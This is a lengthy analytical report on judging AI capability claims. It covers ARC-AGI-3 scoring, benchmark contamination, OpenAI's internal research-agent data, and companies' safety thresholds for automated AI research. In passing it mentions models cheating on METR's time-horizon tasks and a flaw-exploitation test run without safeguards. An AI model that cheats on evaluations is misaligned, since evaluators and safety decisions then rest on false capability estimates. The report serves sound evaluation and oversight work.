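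Astra's near-perfect score depended on both the adapter and the strength of the model, so the headline goes too far in attributing the score to the harness. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two memory features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This large gain still left Sol far below Astra's 99.9%, even allowing for the public games being harder than the hidden ones ARC Prize used to score Astra.

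### Which score a level claim should use

According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

A scaffold, or harness, written for one test can raise a model's score on that test without helping it on others. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote that harness had supplied much of the strategy. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the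 benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

By that standard, a claim about what Astra can do should use the adapter score, because customers can use the same settings and the human testers could remember their thinking between moves. The claim should name the whole system, "GPT-6 Astra with retained reasoning and compaction", because the model does much worse without them.

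The standard harness is better for comparing rival models, though it can still suit one developer's model more than another's. The choice of harness or adapter can also affect which model appears to be ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December, GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, 70.3% to 81.2%, but scored 100% with an adapter.

For some criteria, the choice makes no difference. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. If the criterion is to beat that tester, Astra passes with either harness and Sol fails with either. If the pass mark is 80%, Astra passes only with the adapter. (Astra's scores are from the somewhat easier hidden games, so the comparison with people is approximate.)

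Even a score of 99.9% does not establish that Astra is AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and in September it said again, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of that ability.

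### Token, time and money budgets

A model that runs out of time or tokens may fail a task it could have finished. METR limits both and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

The computing budget can affect whether a model passes a test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI test within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 85% as the score needed for the grand prize. The prize had other conditions, including open-source code, but an assessor who used 85% as the pass mark would have passed o3 only with the larger computing budget.

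On the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort had the highest score and the lowest cost, perhaps because more reasoning about each move led to fewer wasted moves. Since higher effort does not always cost more, a report has to give the actual spending as well as the effort setting. All 12 Astra runs cost more than $10,000, although ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run on the hidden games to that amount.

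### Leaked, broken and missing tasks

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 78.5%, but OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to the test material had affected the scores. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws dating from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

These drops are consistent with leaked material, but they don't show how much of the original score came from it, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. An assessor could separate the two explanations by testing a model trained before either set became public. If that model did equally well on both sets, a newer model's drop would be more likely to come from leakage. The order of the two models did not change, so the old test may still have been good enough to rank them. However, a placement based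 on Astra's 100% would have greatly overstated its ability to exploit new flaws.

OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, and the version it launched refuses to write such attacks. The scores therefore measure the underlying model's capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

Broken tasks usually lower scores because they reject right answers. The audit that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro found about 30% of the public tasks broken. Suppose a model passes 60% of all the tasks and none of the broken ones. It has passed 60 out of every 70 sound tasks, or 86%, so it would miss an 80% pass mark on the full set but meet it on the sound tasks. Some broken tasks inflate the score because they accept wrong answers. No single correction works for both kinds, so an assessor has to remove or repair the broken tasks and score the runs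 again.

A test can also have too few hard tasks to measure a strong model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well Astra solves problems without writing out its reasoning. Its estimate of the 50% horizon ranged from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra came close to the top of the test suite, scoring at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

A suite may have too few tasks only in the range of difficulty that matters. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had 14 tasks of one to four hours, although the leading models' time horizons were in that range for much of 2025. If a model passed seven of those 14 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be roughly 24% to 76%. The total number of tasks can therefore make a measurement look more precise than it is, so a report should also give the number of tasks near the pass mark.

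### Who the people in the comparison are

On the original ARC-AGI test, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. A separate study of 1,729 crowd-workers found an average of 64% on a public set, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The tasks were different, so differences between the two groups of people may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a system that scored 80% could be reported as well above or well below human level, depending on which human score it was compared with.

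The score also depends on how well the people being timed already know the work. METR's contractors are new to each project. If someone familiar with a project needed a third of the time, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to only four hours of that person's work.

METR's comparison between agents and contractors is fair because both are new to the project. It becomes misleading if an employer thinks the agent is being compared with experienced staff. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, nobody should know the game in advance, because the test is meant to measure how well a person or system learns something unfamiliar.

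### Scoring by rule and scoring by experts

A program can score thousands of runs cheaply and by the same rule, but the score depends on which rule people choose. On the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard, giving credit for partly correct work raises Astra's score by about 30 points.

Experts can also reject work for reasons that a program doesn't check, as METR found when it judged agents' work as a whole. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A model can therefore lead a benchmark ranking and still fall short of what an expert would accept. This is one employer's standard for its own kind of work, so other employers might reach a different verdict.

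Expert review is expensive, and experts disagree with one another, so an assessor may want to use it on only a sample. Suppose a program passes 120 (60%) of the 200 tasks in the "Competent" example. Experts review 40 of those passes, chosen at random, and reject 10. If they would reject the same share of the rest, only 90 passes are sound, and the score falls to 45%.

The assessor should also have experts check some of the failures. If they would accept 10% of the 80 failed tasks, eight more tasks pass and the score becomes 49%. The program's score supported a claim of passing more than half of the list, but the corrected score does not.

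### What a report has to disclose

Two placements are comparable only if their tests match on every item below, or if someone has shown that the differences hardly affect the result. The right-hand column fills in the checklist for Astra's 99.9% score, using ARC Prize's results and testing policy.

| What to disclose | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Model version, effort setting and any safeguards removed | GPT-6 Astra, high effort; safeguards not stated |
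| Scaffold, memory settings and tools | Provider Adapter with preserved reasoning and compaction; by default, no code execution or web search |
| Budget and actual cost | Stated limit of $10,000 per run; actual cost $18,817 |
| Task set, and how many tasks are broken or near the pass mark | Semi-Private set of hidden games; neither number stated |
| Possible exposure to the test material | The games pass through the developer's servers, under an agreement not to keep the data |
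| People in the comparison | About 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle-solving ability |
| Scoring rule and any expert review | Actions compared with the median for people who completed each level |
| Treatment of cheating | ARC Prize investigates suspected manipulation and can remove the result |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | One run; no interval |
| Other settings tried | Five other effort levels with the adapter and six with the standard harness, all published |
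| Who ran the test, who funds them and who could block publication | ARC Prize, funded by donors that include AI companies; sponsors cannot edit or delay results |
| Date and later corrections | September 2026; no correction stated |

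## Evidence from real use

Even a test that discloses every condition uses tasks chosen for the test. A company that runs its own agents can also look at what its staff asked them to do, how long they ran, when a person stepped in and whether the result worked. OpenAI published figures like these in September and November 2026. With the September figures, it made its own level claim, that it had built an "automated research intern".

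### What usage records and surveys measure

A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, so differences in scores are fairly easy to interpret. Usage records lack that control, but they cover work that benchmarks rarely include, such as a vague request about a large private codebase from someone who changes their mind halfway through. They can also show how much supervision the agent needed.

The simplest measures count activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, as of mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who works for eight hours while four agents run for six hours each uses three agent-workdays.

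Running time does not measure output, because an agent stuck in a loop adds as much to the total as one doing useful work, and a model that finished the same work in half the time would lower the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described the agents as producing more than three days of "research output" for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science.

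Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher's daily AI use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI said such increases can reflect more activity, a move to more expensive models, or changes in how models and their harnesses behave.

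Some measures are closer to the research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions, so these changes are good evidence that agents help with troubleshooting, though they provide little evidence about the rest of research.

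OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents produced by type of research activity. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. Stating a decision takes far less text than writing a program, so that share would probably be small even if agents were making many of the decisions.

Surveys can capture value that logs don't record. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the answers may be exaggerated. They also depend on what people are used to, since a team that has reorganised its work around agents could lose more by giving them up than it gained by adopting them.

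### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it said its measurements showed that it had reached the goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

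This is more specific than most published level descriptions. It includes a field of work, a task length and a degree of supervision, and OpenAI set the deadline in advance. But it doesn't specify a success rate, how many of the tasks must take several days, or how much direction a person may give before the work no longer counts as the system's own.

The most relevant evidence is how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. The September report found that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks in several length ranges. Humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

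A follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, looked at where agents' performance was uneven. EconoTimes gives these estimates of how often agents finished without any intervention:

| Delegated tasks | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
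| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (1 August to 18 October) |
| Writing code for model inference and serving | not given | 25% (1 August to 18 October) |

Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, converts the 25% into a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding. This overstates the failure rate, because the other 75% includes tasks that an agent completed after a person helped.

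### How OpenAI estimated length and success

METR pays people to do many of its tasks and times how long they take. OpenAI instead estimated how long a person would have needed for each request. For the September report, an AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it found a definite outcome, and omitted chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures do not form a single series.

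Leaving out sessions with unclear outcomes can greatly change the measured success rate. If 30 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear, the reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. It would probably be below 46% if people tend to abandon sessions that are going badly without recording why.

Errors in the time estimates make success appear to fall more slowly with task length than it really does. They will put some one-hour tasks in the two-to-four-hour band and some ten-hour tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band, so each band mixes easier and harder work.

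The classifier may also misjudge success. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects, the judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people gave it. Success may be easier to judge in OpenAI's setting, since a program either runs or doesn't, but the company calls its measurements preliminary. Researchers could estimate the error by checking a random sample of sessions.

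### Whether the data support the claim

The two length bands are enough to roughly draw METR's logistic curve. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the bands gives a slope, b, of about 0.46 for October and 0.69 for March.

| Estimated from the two bands | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Unaided success on a three-day (24-hour) task | 3% | 17% |

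Only October's 50% horizon falls within the range of the data, so the other figures are much less certain. The 80% horizon would be 20 minutes if October's result for the longer band were 34% instead of 35%, and 13 minutes if it were 36%.

By this estimate, agents complete about a sixth of three-day tasks without human intervention. That rate would satisfy a definition that requires only some successes on tasks of a few days, but would fall far short of one that requires an agent to complete most of them alone.

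OpenAI's definition, however, allows human direction. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, the 35% of tasks that succeeded unaided would imply a total success rate above 70%, which might be quite good for an intern. But an intervention could be a one-word answer or an hour of rewriting, and a count of interventions doesn't distinguish between them.

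The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim that OpenAI's agents can often complete well-defined research tasks of up to a day with some supervision. The claim about tasks of a few days is plausible, but it depends on extrapolation, so a cautious assessor would not yet accept it. The large difference between monitoring and inference code also suggests that the claim should name the kinds of research it covers, since the "intern" description would not match the experience of a team that mostly writes serving code.

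A direct test would give agents and human interns the same random sample of requests that need 16 to 40 hours of human work. Both groups would have the same supervisor and the same limit on the supervisor's time, such as two hours per task. The test shouldn't require agents to complete every task alone, because human interns also get stuck and need correcting. The comparison would show whether agents need more help than interns do.

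### People choose what to delegate

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. The Rundown AI's headline, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), leaves out this limit, although the article's summary includes the word "delegated".

Agents' success rate on delegated tasks can differ greatly from their success rate on all tasks. For example, a team of researchers might have 100 tasks of two to four hours each and delegate 40, of which agents complete 46%. The researchers keep the other 60 because they expect agents to do badly on them. If agents would have completed 10% of those, their success rate on all 100 tasks would be about 24%. Delegation can also make agents look worse than they are, if people quickly do the easy tasks themselves and delegate only the ones they are stuck on.

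Changes in what people delegate can also affect the trend. With success rates of 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code, a team that made 20% of its requests for monitoring and 80% for serving code would see an overall rate of 36%. An even split would raise the rate to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI's September report describes changes that could move the average in either direction. Monitoring of training runs grew notably, which would raise the average if agents were already good at it. Researchers also delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which could lower it. Sorting results by length accounts for the increase in task length, but a three-hour task in October could still be harder than a three-hour task in March. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI itself cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in capability for this reason.

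A company could correct for part of this by weighting October's results to match March's mix of tasks. It would get better evidence by saving a random sample of March requests, with the files as they were at the time, and giving them to October's agents. To find out what agents can do across all of a team's work, it would have to assign them some tasks at random, including ones that researchers would rather do themselves.

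### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, used logs to study how much independence people give agents. One of its measures for Claude Code was turn length, the time from a user's message until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

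The 45 minutes are how long the agent worked, so they are not comparable with a time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Turn length also depends on what people ask for. Turn length grew smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that capability was not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or started giving it bigger jobs.

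Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but interrupted it more often. They let it run with full automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

These two changes are consistent with each other, because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But people who dislike an agent tend to stop using it, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. A study would have to follow the same users over time to rule this out.

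The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether users catch the mistakes that matter. In Anthropic's later experiment, only 13.6% of testers rejected a dangerous command. This is better evidence on that point because the researchers knew which action was wrong.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. An assessor who counted only interruptions would overestimate how independently it worked. The AI Agent Index rates Claude Code at Levels 1 to 4. Logs like these could narrow that range by showing how much of a particular company's work is done in each mode.

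### Google's internal findings

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for one of its models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that some components of the process are becoming automated, but that people remain involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation, which is a much weaker condition than AI improving itself without people.

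Automating one part of a project may also do little to speed up the whole. If coding takes a quarter of a project's time and agents make it four times as fast, the project becomes only 1.23 times as fast. Google's researchers could therefore notice a large change in their daily work while the company found no significant acceleration overall. Faster model releases are weak evidence that AI is speeding up development, since a company can release models sooner by using more computing power or changing its schedule.

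User complaints are even harder to interpret. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covers a report that the new model did worse in real use than its high scores suggested. Google disputed the report. Disappointed users are more likely than satisfied ones to speak up. Without a count of the tasks people attempted, an outsider can't tell whether such failures are common.

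### Naam's case against extrapolated horizons

Naam uses the internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular charts of AI progress greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He compares the companies' internal time horizons with METR time horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading edge of AI on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

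Those last two ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The rough curve drawn from OpenAI's two length bands gives 16 minutes, so Naam's figure for OpenAI is at least consistent with the November data.

His explanation is that benchmark makers need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, so they favour clear-cut problems over messy ones. METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks supports this. Benchmark makers also tend to pick tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. Scores on such tasks could rise faster than success on ordinary work.

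Naam lists three objections to his argument: the Epoch index may not be the best measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies, and some real tasks are impossible.

The objection about the index is partly valid. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier suite, and the 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, so the corresponding 50% horizon would be over 100 hours. The gap is smaller with a measured horizon. Under METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, about five times the 2 hours 13 minutes estimated from OpenAI's October data. Some of OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger models by then, which would make the real gap larger.

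A lead by Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the internal data with the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the same models. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR studied research speed at Anthropic in November and found that AI was speeding it up, but METR's published report leaves out some of the evidence.

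Impossible tasks lower horizon estimates most at high success rates. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't access, or to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of requests were like this, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80% of them all. Removing the impossible requests would raise October's estimated 50% horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours and its 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. This correction is substantial but explains less than a factor of three. OpenAI may also have already excluded some impossible tasks because their outcomes were unclear.

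The choice of success rate also matters. METR's 50% horizons are roughly five times as long as its 80% horizons, while on OpenAI's curve the 50% horizon is about eight times as long. Part of that difference may come from errors in OpenAI's time estimates, which flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. The table starts with Naam's two ratios for OpenAI and then changes one assumption at a time.

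| Comparison | Benchmark horizon | OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading edge on 1 September, 80% success | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| Same models, 80% success | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
| Same models, 50% success | 33 hours | 2.2 hours | 15 |
| As above, if a fifth of OpenAI's tasks are impossible | 33 hours | 4.1 hours | 8 |
| As above, if people who know the project need a third of the time | 11 hours | 4.1 hours | 3 |

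METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows it well. The last row allows for this difference, but nobody has measured its size for these tasks, or the share of requests that are impossible. People may also step in when the agent would have finished alone, which lowers the internal figures further.

Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate probably has the opposite effect. If they mostly hand over tasks they expect an agent to complete, its horizon on a random sample of their work would be shorter, and the gap from its benchmark horizon wider. Benchmark horizons seem to overstate how much real research an agent finishes alone, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 15 at 50% success. That is still enough to reduce a "week-level" claim to "day-level" or less.

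Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The estimates from the two length bands also show slow growth at 80%, from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same seven months, doubling about every five months. That growth is slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months implies, but faster than the seven-month doubling time in its original study. On these figures, agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time improved quickly, much faster than their ability to complete short ones reliably.

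## Deciding whether a model has crossed a company's safety threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use evidence about their own research to make safety decisions. Each company's policy sets a level of AI research ability at which extra precautions apply. All three worry that if AI speeds up AI research, new capabilities and dangers could appear faster than people can check them. Someone has to decide whether a model has reached the level set in its company's policy, even when the evidence is unclear.

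### Three definitions of automated AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, 8 July version) has one threshold that models can cross in two ways. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for acceleration and another for automation.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What follows |
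|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown either by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
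| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of AI, with further acceleration likely | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |
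| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Recommended security level 3; a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) and internal approval before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Recommended security level 4; the same safety case and approval |

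The same speed-up could cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's. In OpenAI's example, a fifth of the time between its o1 and o3 models is four weeks, so the full gap was about 20 weeks. If progress became twice as fast, a similar improvement would take about ten weeks. That could meet Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's requires progress to be five times as fast. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially".

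The definitions based on replacing researchers are also vague. "Any team" at Google could mean a single team or every team. The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models are already superhuman at some narrow research tasks, and that OpenAI doesn't specify what else a "superhuman research-scientist" would need. The automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September doesn't settle whether even the High level has been reached, because an intern is presumably less useful than a mid-career engineer.

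Only OpenAI's Critical level requires the company to stop development. Anthropic promises to delay a model that has crossed its threshold only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others. Google DeepMind requires a safety case and approval for release and risky internal use, but explicitly not for further development.

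### When the tests run out

Anthropic's Risk Reports explain whether its models have crossed the company's safety thresholds, and the August 2026 report contains the best-documented decision of that year. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

A model that fails a test of research skills probably can't replace a research team. A model that passes nearly all of the test might be able to, but the test can't confirm this because its tasks are much easier than running a research programme. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its assessment and relied on other evidence.

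Some of the evidence measured speed. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This test has no obvious maximum score, but covers only one part of research. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

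### Asking staff how much faster they work

Anthropic had also surveyed its staff. A survey can cover parts of the job that no test does, such as choosing which experiment to run, but the answers vary widely. An Anthropic system card quoted by wunan, a LessWrong forum user, reported a median self-reported gain of two times and an average of more than three among heavy users. The figure for Mythos Preview was four times. By October 2026, some estimates in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, were as high as 12 times.

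These people may not have been answering the same question. Someone who answers "four times" may only mean they write four times as much code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for "four times". Under it, the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

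METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on a survey and other non-public evidence. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

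Even accurate answers would need converting, because Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress and not the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a simple way to do this. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time. If both matter equally, making researchers L times as fast makes better algorithms arrive only √L times as fast. Better algorithms are also just one source of progress, since companies train models with more computing power each year. Anthropic's policy uses an example in which computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain per year. Putting the two together, the overall speed-up is:

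(1 + √L)/2

| Researchers' speed with AI (L) | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Under this model, Anthropic would be below its threshold if the true figure were two or four times and above it if the figure were 12 times, so the survey answers fall on both sides of the threshold. Cotra thinks the gain needed today is probably around ten times, because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that this is close to the staff's figure of 12. This agreement is weak support, because the model is rough and the people polled had given their answers little thought.

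### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also acknowledged that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

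The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but omitted the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

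Anthropic's ruling shows why a safety policy needs a rule for unclear evidence. The best estimate, 1.97, is below the threshold, which is enough if the policy goes by the best estimate but far too close if the company has to be confident that it hasn't crossed. OpenAI took the more cautious approach to a different danger in August. According to its announcement, test results and expert opinion led it to conclude that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused work on the model. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had gathered more evidence, decided that Astra did meet the Critical level for cybersecurity, and set stronger safeguards for its release.

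### METR's ruling on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR had made its own ruling on an OpenAI threshold, concluding that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the Critical level for self-improvement. It could not base this on Sol's time horizon, because the estimate ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

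The ruling is probably right, because a fivefold speed-up or a superhuman scientist is a very high threshold. But the reasoning works only while evaluators are confident that the best existing models are well below it. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, an evaluator could clear every one on these grounds, even after one has crossed the threshold. Evaluators therefore need to measure absolute capability from time to time, and the time-horizon suite could no longer provide that measurement.

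The ruling also does not cover the High level. It was still an improvement on the GPT-5.5 system card, in which self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outside evaluator had examined, according to the post on OpenAI's red line.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

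Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Equal gains on the index may not represent equal progress, so fitting a different curve to the scores could also change the 1.9 estimate.

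Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The choice of models also affects how the trend looks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that public models alone could suggest one jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady trend. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

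Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

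Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic told investors in its November stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both positions are compatible with the policy's wording, which sets the threshold at twice the rate of progress in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. METR's baseline is a 19-month stretch that may not be the fastest. If the fastest period was 20% quicker than that baseline, the ratio of current to earlier progress falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

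The policy also seems to require progress at double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, progress without it would run at about 1.18 times the old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and the actual rate is again only 1.6 times that. On this strict reading, METR's central figures don't meet the requirement, though the top of its interval, 2.8, would. The redacted evidence might support a higher or lower figure.

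### What the companies could remove

Both of METR's rulings depended on information that the companies controlled.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Research at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
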